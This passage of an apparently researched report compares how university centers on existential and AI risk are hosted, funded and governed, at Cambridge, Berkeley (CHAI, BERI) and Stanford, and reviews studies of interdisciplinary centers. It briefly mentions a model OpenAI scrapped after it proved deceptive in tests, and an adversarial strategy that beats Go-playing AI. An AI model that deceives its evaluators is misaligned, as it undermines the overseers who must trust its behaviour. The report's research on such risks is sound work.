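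Humanities departments elsewhere in Britain have fared worse. *University of Exeter cuts an 'existential threat to humanities'*, in Times Higher Education, reports the union at Exeter as saying that management wanted to remove 115 full-time posts from the school that includes the humanities, and 38 from two others. No comparable plan for Arts and Humanities at Cambridge seems to have become public. If one came, the Institute's place in the School would expose it to cuts unrelated to AI or existential risk. Its fixed-term posts would be the easiest to cut, but its fees and grants would be a reason to spare it. The School was still advertising new posts for CSER in early 2026, so it was willing then to let the center grow.

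### The dispute over intellectual independence

The Cambridge centers have lasted, and they now have permanent posts. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and once assessed CSER for a grant-making fund, argued in April 2024 that they gave up too much to achieve this. He was writing in an online discussion of FHI's closure, after Ó hÉigeartaigh had put much of the blame on Bostrom's handling of Oxford.

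Habryka thought that universities press unusual institutes to become conventional and that most give in. Bostrom did not, and Habryka could not think of another institution in a similar position that had kept its independence and integrity for as long as FHI. By this standard, FHI was a success even though it closed. Habryka thought the Cambridge centers had done more harm than good, so he distrusted advice from someone who had helped lead them. He also suggested that FHI should have resisted Oxford harder, for example by threatening to leave, even if that meant closing sooner.

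Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed that the centers had been bad for the world, but conceded that they were quite different from what he would have built, better in some ways and perhaps worse in others. He had taken the CSER job reluctantly, at Bostrom's encouragement. He was far from being a professor, and the center already had a senior board of professors who mostly worked outside the field and saw it differently from him. The founder whose views were closest to his stayed out of running the center. By 2015 he saw how much this might limit him and talked to Bostrom about resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay. His job at CSER was to carry out a shared vision in which he had one voice among many, and at CFI he developed one of several separate programs.

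This account supports part of Habryka's case, because the person at CSER with the most experience of FHI's way of working did not control the agenda. But the constraint that person describes came from the center's own board and his junior rank. He does not say that CRASSH, the School or any other host told CSER what to study, and the Institute did not exist yet. An independent nonprofit with the same board could have had the same disagreement.

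Ó hÉigeartaigh and Habryka were also arguing about different things. Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes a loss of independence, which concerns who chooses the research. A board that prefers work on biodiversity to work on AI limits a director's independence without making anyone dishonest. Habryka's more serious charge is about integrity, which concerns whether researchers report what they believe and follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion. The discussion contains very little evidence for that charge. When another participant objected, Habryka answered that a full case would take dozens of pages and that people should not hold criticism of organizations to a higher standard of proof than praise. That complaint is reasonable, but it gives readers no evidence to check.

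In a reply mainly about FHI, Ó hÉigeartaigh praised Bostrom for protecting the institute's intellectual independence and accepted that this had sometimes lost it goodwill in Oxford. But he thought FHI's fights over procedure had used up goodwill it needed for more important disputes. If he is right, FHI could have been easier to work with and just as original. After the exchange and private conversations with other former FHI staff, Habryka partly came to share this view, agreeing that FHI had been impractical in dealing with Oxford and that this had hurt both sides. He did not withdraw his criticism of the Cambridge centers.

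CSER's 2019 report to its Management Board lists a workshop that drew more than 20 papers on AI safety, exercises in which people from leading AI laboratories played out possible futures, and advice on AI governance written with FHI researchers for a United Nations panel. It also lists a study of business school rankings, research on how investors should respond to climate change, and Partha Dasgupta's books on extinction and population. Dasgupta, an economist, chaired the board, according to the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*.

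A center meant to join disciplines would be expected to cover many subjects, and CSER had always counted environmental collapse among the risks it studied. A critic could still say that it had spread itself over respectable topics, some of them distant from human extinction. The report shows that the board had not pushed out work on advanced AI. But CSER wrote the report for the board and then published it, so the report is unlikely to include projects that the board had discouraged.

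Better evidence would start with those projects. Board minutes and rejected proposals could show whether professors from outside the field had blocked research on AI risk, and what reasons they gave. Drafts could show whether anyone had softened a conclusion to avoid embarrassing the university. Specialists could also compare papers from CSER, CFI and FHI without being told which center produced each one. However, this would measure quality and originality more than integrity, and the specialists would easily recognize FHI's most distinctive authors.

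A fair comparison would also have to consider that after 2020 FHI could hardly hire anyone for more than three years, though its remaining researchers may have been free to think as they liked. The most useful witnesses would be people who had worked at both FHI and the Cambridge centers and no longer depended on either university. Ó hÉigeartaigh has worked at both, but he still directs a program at Cambridge, and he wrote that professional constraints limit what he can say about the centers there.

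## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, works on keeping AI systems under human control even when they make better decisions than people do. Its founder, Stuart Russell, is a professor of computer science who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. CHAI's staff are mostly computer scientists, and they work in a computer science department where several of the center's leaders have permanent jobs. FHI, by contrast, was part of a philosophy faculty even though most of its staff were not philosophers.

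### Founding and administrative home

The center opened in August 2016, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell already had some funding for this kind of research, which Open Philanthropy (2016) lists as about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, which was also funding Cambridge's CFI. Most of this money was already committed, and Russell did not plan to announce a center without much more funding.

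Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to support the center. It wanted AI safety to become an accepted part of machine learning, and it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than Russell. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

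CHAI has ties to several parts of the university. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) describes it as embedded in the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and CITRIS, an interdisciplinary technology institute, has described it as "at CITRIS". Donors make checks payable to the UC Berkeley Foundation (CHAI, *Donate*). The clearest evidence of its administrative home is the university's job posting, *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026), which places it in the Computer Science Division. This division is part of the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, unlike Oxford's divisions, which sit above departments. CHAI is therefore an institute within a single faculty, though it also has branches at Cornell and Michigan.

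### Ten years of gifts

The first grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell had estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In January 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). That is about $2.4 million a year, still far below the $7 million Russell had estimated. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $799,000 through the university's foundation in 2020. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022.

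Open Philanthropy's three grants to the university total $17.7 million, almost exactly what it gave Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Most of the researchers at Oxford depended on that money for their jobs, but Berkeley already employed CHAI's professors, so the grants could go toward students, postdoctoral researchers and staff. If the money stopped, CHAI would shrink to a few professors and the students they could support in other ways.

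The 2021 grant was due to run out around January 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced it. The latest annual report that CHAI lists covers the year to May 2023. The center has kept recruiting. In February 2026 the university advertised a one-year, full-time research scientist post there, paying $124,200 to $156,000. Russell also still speaks publicly about AI risk. In October 2026 he welcomed OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had proved deceptive in tests, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

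### Safety research that counts as computer science

Most AI systems pursue a fixed objective, such as keeping people on a website for as long as possible. CHAI wants machines that try to help people but are unsure what people want and have to learn it from their behavior. Its researchers model this as an "assistance game" between a human and a machine that does not fully know the human's preferences.

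One version concerns a robot that could disable its own off switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot is considering an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone, and the owner knows which case is real and turns the robot off in the bad one, the average rises to 6, so the robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to let the owner decide.

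The worry behind this is old, and a philosopher could have written an essay about it, but an AI conference can also review it because it is stated mathematically. Russell (2022) says in *CHAI Progress Report* that the center aimed most of its research papers at the most selective mainstream conferences so that its ideas would not stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". Between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, its researchers published 54 papers. Later, they and several collaborators showed that a simple strategy that no human player would fall for could beat AI programs that play the board game Go better than any person, and a leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper. A computer science department can credit such work toward a degree or a promotion even if nobody on the committee cares about existential risk. FHI's reports and advice to governments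 were much harder for philosophers to credit.

Students also join CHAI through the department's ordinary admissions process. In CHAI's *Our People*, the computer scientist Emma Pierson asks prospective doctoral students to apply to Berkeley and mention her name. CHAI had roughly 25 doctoral students in 2022. Its professors can supervise students in their own department, and the students leave with a degree that other employers recognize. Former CHAI students have become assistant professors at MIT, Princeton and Stanford, and others have joined Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

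The center's leaders also have a say in the department, because tenured professors at the University of California ordinarily vote on new faculty appointments in their own departments. Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan all have permanent posts in Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, and Russell once chaired the department. Three votes decide little in a large department, but the three professors can explain the center's work to their colleagues before a misunderstanding turns into a dispute. Bostrom was also a professor in his host faculty, so the title alone does not provide this protection.

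If the department turned against CHAI, it could still take back some rooms or refuse to renew a postdoctoral contract. A freeze like the one at FHI would hurt the center, but the professors would keep their jobs, their students and the ability to apply for grants in their own names.

This protection belongs to the professors, though, and the center depends heavily on one of them. Russell, who received his first degree in 1982, supervises most of the current students and postdoctoral researchers whose profiles name a supervisor. CHAI's survival after he retires depends on whether another senior professor wants to lead it, and perhaps on whether donors would trust that person as much.

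### The disciplines outside the department

CHAI lists ten core faculty members. Eight are computer scientists, and the other two are psychologists who have moved from Berkeley to Princeton.

People from those fields appear mainly among the center's 30 affiliates. Some work elsewhere at Berkeley, such as the philosophers Niko Kolodny and Wesley Holliday and the economist Demian Pouzo. Others work outside Berkeley, including Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins. The center can invite affiliates to workshops or propose joint papers, but another employer decides what they teach and whether to promote them. It can also lose local experts through decisions it has no part in. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who studies how people should make decisions under risk, returned to Princeton after 12 years at Berkeley.

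Being based in computer science limits CHAI less on some subjects than on others. A machine that serves many people has to weigh their conflicting preferences, a problem that economists and moral philosophers have long studied. Russell taught a graduate course on it with professors from both fields in spring 2020. CHAI has also extended a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that under certain conditions a rational society should rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The center's version allows for members who disagree about the facts. Computer scientists can do this kind of economics because it is mathematical. It is harder to write a conference paper about who has the right to build a powerful AI system, and a computer science department has few people qualified to judge the answer.

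CHAI's policy work depends a good deal on Russell's reputation and on staff without professorships. Russell's 2023 report lists his meetings with officials in London, Washington, Singapore and Beijing, among other places. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist with degrees in computer science and journalism, helped write a brief for the US Supreme Court on social media algorithms. His co-authors included Brandie Nonnecke, a CHAI affiliate from Berkeley's public policy school. Brian Judge, who has a doctorate in political science, was a research fellow at CHAI, but his position had only temporary funding, like those of FHI's non-philosophers.

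The center cannot create permanent posts in AI safety on its own either. Its core faculty includes two assistant professors, Pierson and Serina Chang, who both work largely on health and social questions. They broaden the center, but their presence also suggests that its permanent membership depends on whom the department hires for its own reasons.

### An outside charity that buys and hires

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an independent charity, not part of the university, that gives university research groups free help with things they find slow or impossible to arrange through their own administrators. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and part-time research scientist at CHAI, founded it in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn alone. It has since grown well beyond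 Berkeley. BERI has supported over 105 groups and projects, according to its *Our featured collaborations*.

A donor who wants to help CHAI can give to the university, to BERI or to both. In December 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CHAI $799,000 through the university's foundation and gave BERI $247,000 for its work with the center (CHAI, 2020). Open Philanthropy has also used both routes.

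| Date | Funder | Amount to BERI | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | Machine-learning engineers for CHAI |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $705,000 | Researchers on BERI's payroll and other support |
| December 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $247,000 | Collaboration with CHAI |
| February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster and someone to help run it |
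| After February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,050,000 | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

The internship grant began as $500,000, and Open Philanthropy had more than doubled it by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. These five grants come to about $3.4 million. The same two funders gave about $18.5 million through the university, so roughly 15% of the total went through BERI.

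Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 to set up an in-house computing cluster for CHAI, buy computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator. If the money had gone to the university, CHAI would have needed the university to approve the purchases and create the administrator's job. BERI, a charity, could sign the contracts itself. The grant also avoided the university's overhead charge, though if the machines ran on campus, somebody there still had to provide a room and electricity.

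CHAI got its cluster without changing hosts, and its professors, postdoctoral researchers and students stayed where they were. BERI took over the decisions about when to buy and whom to hire with one sum of money, which gave the center more control over its budget without reducing the department's powers. BERI does the same for smaller needs. At one point it employed Russell's executive assistant, who worked for CHAI and lived in San Diego.

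A charity like BERI might have hired the software engineers FHI wanted for its pandemic forecasts, but FHI's own supporting charity was far smaller. BERI also serves many groups, so it can keep experienced administrators busy even when one group needs little help.

BERI cannot create a professorship or postdoctoral post at Berkeley, or admit a student. If the department refused to appoint a researcher, BERI could hire that person, but the job would not come with a university position, and the university would still decide whether to provide an office or a network account. BERI also cannot overrule the department on a contract or grant that the university holds.

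The arrangement also makes responsibility less clear. A BERI employee may work every day with university employees, but each organization has its own rules on hiring, safety and complaints. The organizations also share people. Critch has worked at CHAI, founded BERI and supported the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funded both. These ties probably speed up work, but they also leave fewer outsiders in a position to question a decision.

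## University-wide and policy institutes at Stanford

Some institutes at Stanford University in California report to the central university rather than to a school or department. One of them, the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has grown quickly. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a much smaller group, was also outside the departments, in a policy center shared by one of these institutes and the law school. It lost its leaders in 2023 and 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation.

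### Reporting to the dean of research

Computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, James Landay and Chris Manning founded HAI in 2019 with John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost (chief academic officer). Research Live's *Stanford University launches AI institute* reported that HAI had 200 participating faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools and planned to appoint at least 20 more.

Stanford classes HAI as an independent institute. Under the university's policy *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers* (1982, last revised in 2007), such an institute involves faculty from more than one school and reports to the vice provost and dean of research. No department chair can freeze its hiring, as the philosophy faculty did to FHI. Departments have most of their influence before an institute exists, when its founders need the relevant chairs and deans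 to endorse the idea. Fewer officials can therefore obstruct HAI than could obstruct FHI, but the vice provost reviews it periodically and can renew it, change its charter, turn it into a department or close it.

The policy requires a tenured director and requires founders to name possible future directors, but it does not specify who appoints them. In May 2026 the university announced that Landay, until then a co-director, would lead HAI alone. The university did not say who had chosen Landay, but the central university probably made the decision.

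HAI also has access to Stanford's leadership. Li now advises the university's president, Jonathan Levin, on AI and co-chairs HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of the university. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), Hennessy said the council would help find the resources HAI needs. FHI, by contrast, had to ask a donor to approach Oxford's vice-chancellor on its behalf, and that went badly. But HAI's access is due in large part to the careers of the people involved, so another independent institute would not automatically have it.

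### Grants to other schools and appointments of its own

HAI gives grants, funded largely by donors, to faculty across the university. Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026) reports $60 million in cumulative grant funding for HAI, which seems to mean grants it has awarded. Over seven years, that averages about $8.6 million a year, or about $21,000 a year for each of the 400 scholars in its network, though the real distribution must be much less even. According to Schema Knowledgebase's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI)*, a reference entry that cites HAI's own news, $14 million went to small seed grants, which then attracted $25 million from elsewhere. Another $27.6 million went to a program of larger grants.

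These grants probably protect HAI better than its place on the organization chart does. A professor of medicine or history who has received a seed grant has some reason to defend HAI if a dean complains about it. FHI offered other departments some funded doctoral students, but its own faculty mostly noticed the paperwork.

Most of Stanford's independent institutes cannot appoint faculty. Stanford's *Faculty and Academic Affairs* lists five exceptions, including HAI and the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). These institutes may appoint senior fellows and center fellows, who count as members of the professoriate. The provost still controls the posts. Under Stanford's *Appointments, Reappointments and Promotions in the Professoriate*, the provost also normally reviews each institute's appointment authority every ten years.

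A senior fellow whose whole job is at HAI cannot have tenure. The most they can get is a "continuing term", which has no end date but which the university can terminate for financial reasons with 14 months' notice. Center fellows get only fixed terms. Many fellows avoid these limits by holding a main post in a department and a second one at the institute.

A list of appointments from Stanford University (2024) gives the computer scientist Yejin Choi a continuing term as a senior fellow at HAI from September 2024. A later list (Stanford University, 2024) adds a tenured professorship in computer science from June 2025. HAI could offer a senior job without waiting for a department, which FHI found nearly impossible. But tenure came with the professorship, so someone whose work fit no department could stay at HAI for years without getting tenure.

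Professors elsewhere in the university also have a say in what these fellows may do. In February 2020, Stanford's Faculty Senate voted to let center fellows lead research grants and act as the main advisor on doctoral dissertations. The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate gives Academic Council membership to center fellows* (2020) quotes political scientist Judith Goldstein's objection that center fellows might not have the right interests or training for that role. Under this rule, HAI's fellows can supervise students, but HAI cannot admit students or award degrees. It can offer courses for credit only jointly with a department.

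### How much of HAI's work concerns severe risk

Severe AI risk appears to be a small part of HAI's work, though HAI publishes no figure for it. HAI's three current priorities, none of which mentions catastrophe, are using AI and data science for discovery, changing education, and studying and shaping AI's effects on society. Its centers study the digital economy, the science of intelligence, technology that helps older people live at home, and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most current AI products depend. When HAI announced six new senior fellows, bringing the total to 22, Landay listed AI safety as one of their subjects, along with economics and design.

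Landay connects safety with openness, arguing that nobody can tell whether a system is safe or harmful without knowing what is in it. Some researchers who study severe risk would disagree, because releasing a dangerous model openly also helps people who want to misuse it. Stanford has a separate Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated faculty come from departments including aeronautics, computer science and management science.

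HAI's success is only weak evidence of how a university-wide institute on existential risk would fare. Levin calls HAI "the front door for AI at Stanford", and a university is unlikely to close an institute that important over missing risk assessments, whereas FHI was never that important to Oxford.

### Budget cuts and a merger

Stanford has been short of money. Federal agencies had terminated 82 of its grants by 24 September 2025, according to the university's *Updates on Federal Agency Activities, Marlowe, C-ShaRP; Research Support Services* (2025). Those grants had budgets totaling $41.2 million, of which $11.7 million was unspent.

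On 15 January 2026 the university closed Stanford Digital Education because of budget cuts. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Digital Education shuts doors* (2026) reports that the program had reached 2,612 high school students with online Stanford courses since 2021. A vice provost's office ran it, which put it very close to the center of the university, but a unit with no school above it may be more exposed when the central university has to cut its own spending.

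No comparable cut at HAI has become public. Stanford HAI was hiring for a new laboratory on AI in organizations, due to open in early 2026. In May the university merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, which brought the Marlowe computing cluster and a fellowship program. Landay wants the merged institute to support teams of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers, which few individual professors could afford to assemble. Combining the two administrations might also save money, though Stanford did not give that as a reason.

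Stanford Data Science lost its separate name in the merger. Emmanuel Candès, the statistician who had launched it, became an associate director of HAI. Guido Imbens, an economist who had directed it for the previous year and helped lead the transition, returned to teaching and research. The merger shows how much the central university can reorganize without involving a department.

### The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

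Stanford's main group on existential risk, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, is much smaller than HAI. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine specializing in infectious diseases, and Paul Edwards, director of the program on science, technology and society, launched it in May 2020 with help from the university's student effective altruists. The two were already teaching a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" to about 100 students. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) names FSI as the initiative's host. The initiative focused on students and in its first summer offered $7,500 each for 10 to 20 undergraduate projects. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* describes a later grant of $1.5 million over two years for fellowships, research, speakers and faculty support.

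MATS, the initiative's best-known offshoot, has left Stanford and now describes itself as independent. It trains people for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,008,127 for its second cohort and sent the money to BERI, the charity that also supports CHAI. MATS's chief executive, Ryan Kidd, earlier did alignment research for the Stanford initiative.

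The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative is still active on a modest scale. The site menu on its *Emma Beharry* page lists undergraduate fellowships only for 2020 and 2021, but a conference or symposium for every year from 2023 to 2026. The most recent was in April 2026 at FSI's security center, with Stuart Russell of CHAI among the speakers and Luby at the closing session, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026). Luby's professorship is in the medical school and doesn't depend on the initiative, so the initiative could shrink to little more than a yearly event without its founder losing his job.

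### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Internet Observatory studied the abuse of social media, including child exploitation and false claims about elections and vaccines. It did not work on existential risk, but centers that do could face similar trouble, since research on AI governance can also anger companies and politicians. The Observatory was part of the Cyber Policy Center, which FSI shares with the law school. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, was its founding director in 2019. By 2024 the Observatory had a team of eight.

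The Observatory's most controversial project was the Election Integrity Partnership, which it ran with the University of Washington to track rumors about the 2020 and 2022 elections. Renée DiResta, the Observatory's research manager, helped lead the work. In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, DiResta (2026) writes that the analysts on the 2020 project, most of them undergraduates, opened a file on each rumor and sometimes alerted a social media company when a post seemed to break its rules. The companies did nothing in response to about two-thirds of the alerts, and when they did act, they mostly added a label.

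Republicans in Congress saw this as censorship and alleged that academics, technology companies and government agencies had colluded to suppress conservative speech, which the researchers denied. Conservative groups sued the Observatory or its researchers three times. A House subcommittee led by Jim Jordan, a Republican from Ohio, subpoenaed documents from Stanford. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the committee's requests also covered students and that the committee published their names.

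Stanford spent millions of dollars on the legal defense. If the eight staff cost an average of $200,000 each per year (an invented but plausible figure), the team cost $1.6 million a year, and defending the Observatory probably cost more than running it for a year.

Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. DiResta left in June 2024 after the university did not renew her contract. Another contract expired, and the remaining staff were told to look for other jobs. Jeff Hancock, a communication professor and the Observatory's faculty sponsor, took over what was left.

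Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory. In Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024), a spokesperson said that the Observatory's work, including child safety research, a journal and an annual conference, would continue under new leadership. The spokesperson also condemned the lawsuits and investigations for chilling legitimate research. A statement on the Observatory's website said that outside pressure had not closed it, but its founding grants would soon run out.

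Critics of that account thought Stanford had given in. Platformer, the technology newsletter that broke the story, concluded that the university seemed to find the Observatory more trouble than it was worth. DiResta is grateful that Stanford fought in court, but she blames the closure on lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure, and complains that the university would not publicly correct falsehoods about the Observatory's work. The Observatory's opponents also believed the pressure had worked, and were delighted. Jordan wrote "Free speech wins again!", and The Washington Times reported that free-speech advocates had welcomed the news.

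The funding and political explanations overlap. Grants from 2019 would have been running out by 2024 anyway, but the Observatory had to seek new ones while its researchers were answering subpoenas, and donors had reason to expect trouble if they gave. Politics seems to have mattered, because election research, the main target, ended while child safety work, the journal and the conference survived. The journal had its own grant, which explains its survival. Otherwise, either Stanford dropped the most controversial work or donors would no longer pay for it, and the attacks probably had an effect in both cases.

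The courts were too slow to help. America First Legal, run by the former Trump adviser Stephen Miller, filed one of the suits in May 2023, and Judge Terry Doughty did not dismiss it until 1 July 2026, two years after DiResta had left. He dismissed it because the plaintiffs could not show that the researchers had caused any company to restrict the plaintiffs' accounts. According to Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, Doughty first barred the plaintiffs from suing again and then removed the bar without explanation.

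### Outside pressure and short contracts

FHI's trouble came from its own host, which stopped it from hiring even though a donor was willing to pay. The Observatory's host paid for lawyers and defended the research, at least for a time. The Observatory's opponents were outside the university and could subpoena its documents whether the center was in a philosophy faculty or a policy institute. A center facing such opponents mainly needs a host that can afford a long legal defense and is willing to keep paying for it. A rich university can do this more easily than a small charity, which is a reason for a center not to leave its university and become independent.

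Even so, the outside pressure worked partly through decisions inside Stanford. The university chose not to renew DiResta's contract and has not published its reasons. As at FHI, soft money made this easy, because contracts could be left to expire. Stanford could then answer critics of the departures by citing the work that continued.

Stamos and DiResta had no tenured posts to return to. Hancock had a professorship and a separate laboratory, the Stanford Social Media Lab, so he could take in the remaining projects. CHAI's professors could similarly continue their work if Berkeley turned against the center. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks focused on Stamos and DiResta, and Hancock was not one of the defendants DiResta lists. Tenure would also not have protected the students whose names the committee published.

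Stanford's policy requires independent institutes to have a tenured director, which already guards against part of this problem. The Observatory was a program inside a policy center, where a tenured professor could sponsor the work while people on temporary contracts ran it and represented it in public.

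## What studies of university research centers have found

A dozen centers are too few to show how placement usually affects research. Sociologists and scholars of public administration have studied larger numbers of university centers, mostly American ones in science and engineering. They typically study professors who have a permanent job in a department and also belong to a center. Many researchers at the Oxford and Cambridge centers had no post elsewhere, so some of the findings apply to them much better than others.

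### Selection into centers

Center members publish more than other academics on average, either because centers help them or because centers attract people who were already doing well. Sabharwal and Hu (2013), in *Participation in university-based research centers*, collected the CVs of 402 professors at American research universities who studied how people learn, in fields such as psychology and education. The 145 who belonged to a center published an average of 21.7 articles between 1999 and 2008, compared with 14.9 for the rest. But 64% of the center members were full professors, compared with 48% of the others, and full professors publish more whether or not they belong to a center.

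| Rank | Articles, center members | Articles, others | Grants, center members | Grants, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 13.0 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Associate professor | 17.5 | 13.6 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Full professor | 24.6 | 17.4 | 9.6 | 5.2 |

Only the differences among full professors are statistically significant. Assistant professors who belonged to centers published slightly more articles than those who didn't, but after adjusting for how recently each person finished a doctorate, they published fewer, at 1.7 a year compared with 2.0. Going by Sabharwal and Hu's percentages, only about ten assistant professors in the sample belonged to a center, so this is very weak evidence about junior academics.

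Sabharwal and Hu then adjusted for rank, experience, gender and several other factors, and the center members' overall lead disappeared. They interpret the result as 18% fewer articles for all center members, though chance could explain it (p = 0.08). But their model lets the effect differ by rank, so the 18% applies only to assistant professors, and it excludes a small gain that the model adds for each center a person joins. With that gain included, the coefficients add up to about 13% fewer articles for an assistant professor in one center and 17% more for a full professor in one center. The model also holds constant the number of co-authored articles, which are part of the total. If centers help people mainly by finding them co-authors, this adjustment hides some of the benefit.

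A study that follows the same people over time can separate the two explanations better. Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues (2018), in *Superstars in the making*, used Stanford records from 1993 to 2014 to compare professors' center memberships in one year with their activity in the next. They found that both explanations were true. Productive faculty were more likely to join centers, and after joining they became even more active in publishing, winning grants, advising students and appearing in the media. The gains were larger than those from joint or courtesy appointments in a second department. But a professor who has just secured a large grant may join a center because of it, and the next year's output could then be wrongly credited to the center. Stanford is also far richer than most universities, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

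Part of the selection into research centers is deliberate. In *The Semiformal Organization*, Biancani, McFarland and Dahlander (2014) describe memberships that a university sponsors but professors join voluntarily. They find that Stanford could use these memberships to shape collaboration and productivity. A university can rarely order a chemist to work with a lawyer, but it can create a center that both may choose to join.

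In *Encouraging Innovation*, Ahn and colleagues (2022) found that faculty at one American university who joined interdisciplinary teams and won funding from the university's own programs were no more or less likely than others to be "superstars". These programs may attract a wider range of people than an established center does.

Star researchers may still matter more once the work begins. In *Streams of Thought*, Rawlings, McFarland and colleagues traced how references spread from one researcher's papers to another's among 1,007 faculty members at one university between 1997 and 2006. Links between the university's divisions grew denser, with star researchers leading the change and ideas increasingly flowing through them. Such a network is vulnerable when a star retires, and CHAI faces the same risk.

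A center may change little if it mostly gathers people who already work together. The Social Science Research Council's *Interdisciplinary Research* reports on a study of American interdisciplinary centers and programs and concludes that many such initiatives are "merely reconfigurations of old studies". *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns* (Bishop, Huck and colleagues, 2014) found better results at a single institute for mathematics and biology. Membership had a significant positive effect on collaboration and a moderate one on publishing in new fields. Participants credited organized leadership and the chance to work with people they would not otherwise have met. The researchers were at the University of Tennessee, which hosted the institute, so they were not entirely outside observers.

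### Fewer papers and more citations

Joining a center is different from doing interdisciplinary work, and the best-known study of the work itself used center members as its sample. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of a paper they published in 2017, examined 854 scientists at 52 American centers that work with industry, and about 32,000 of their articles. Instead of asking scientists whether their research was interdisciplinary, they scored each article by the fields of the works it cited:

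score = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of an article's references that come from fields i and j, and sᵢⱼ is how similar the two fields are, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every pair of fields, including each field paired with itself. If half of an article's references are to chemical engineering and half to civil engineering, with an invented similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.10. If the second field is anthropology instead, with a similarity of 0.1, the score rises to 0.45. Citing many closely related fields therefore adds little to the score.

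The final version of *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey 2018) found that interdisciplinarity scores 0.10 higher were associated with 9.6% fewer articles over a career and 6.2% more citations. The 2015 draft, whose estimates differ somewhat, predicted that a scientist more interdisciplinary than 80% of the sample would publish 24 articles and have 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for one more interdisciplinary than only 20%. The more interdisciplinary scientists also had more varied results, with both more successes and more failures.

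The delay seems to arise during the research, before submission. Among 711 articles in two journals, the interdisciplinary ones did not spend longer under review. The penalty was smaller for teams that had worked together before, and there was none for scientists who wrote in several fields but kept each paper within one. A center with both philosophers and economists can therefore look broad but avoid the penalty because nobody is combining the two subjects.

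Leahey and colleagues also compared papers from the five years before a center opened with papers from the five years after. Center membership did not reduce the drawbacks of interdisciplinary research or increase its benefits. This is compatible with the Stanford findings, because a center may bring professors more money and students, and so help them publish more papers of every kind, without making it easier for a chemist to learn economics.

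The same problem exists in the humanities, where people more often work alone. Leahey and a colleague interviewed 18 scholars of literature, history and philosophy who already had tenure when they won year-long fellowships to train in a second field. Sixteen mentioned the extra mental effort and 14 the extra time. One philosopher thought that philosophers who do interdisciplinary work should be able to publish in the other discipline's journals, a standard that would exclude much work on existential risk. Just over half of the 34 fellows selected for the study agreed to talk, so people with strong feelings about the experience may be over-represented.

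### Grant applications that span several fields

Interdisciplinary proposals also do worse in open competition for public money. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's main program for fundamental research between 2010 and 2014. Applicants had to choose research fields from a list of 1,238 and state what percentage of the project belonged to each field they chose. Bromham and colleagues used these answers to score each proposal from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mixture of very distant fields.

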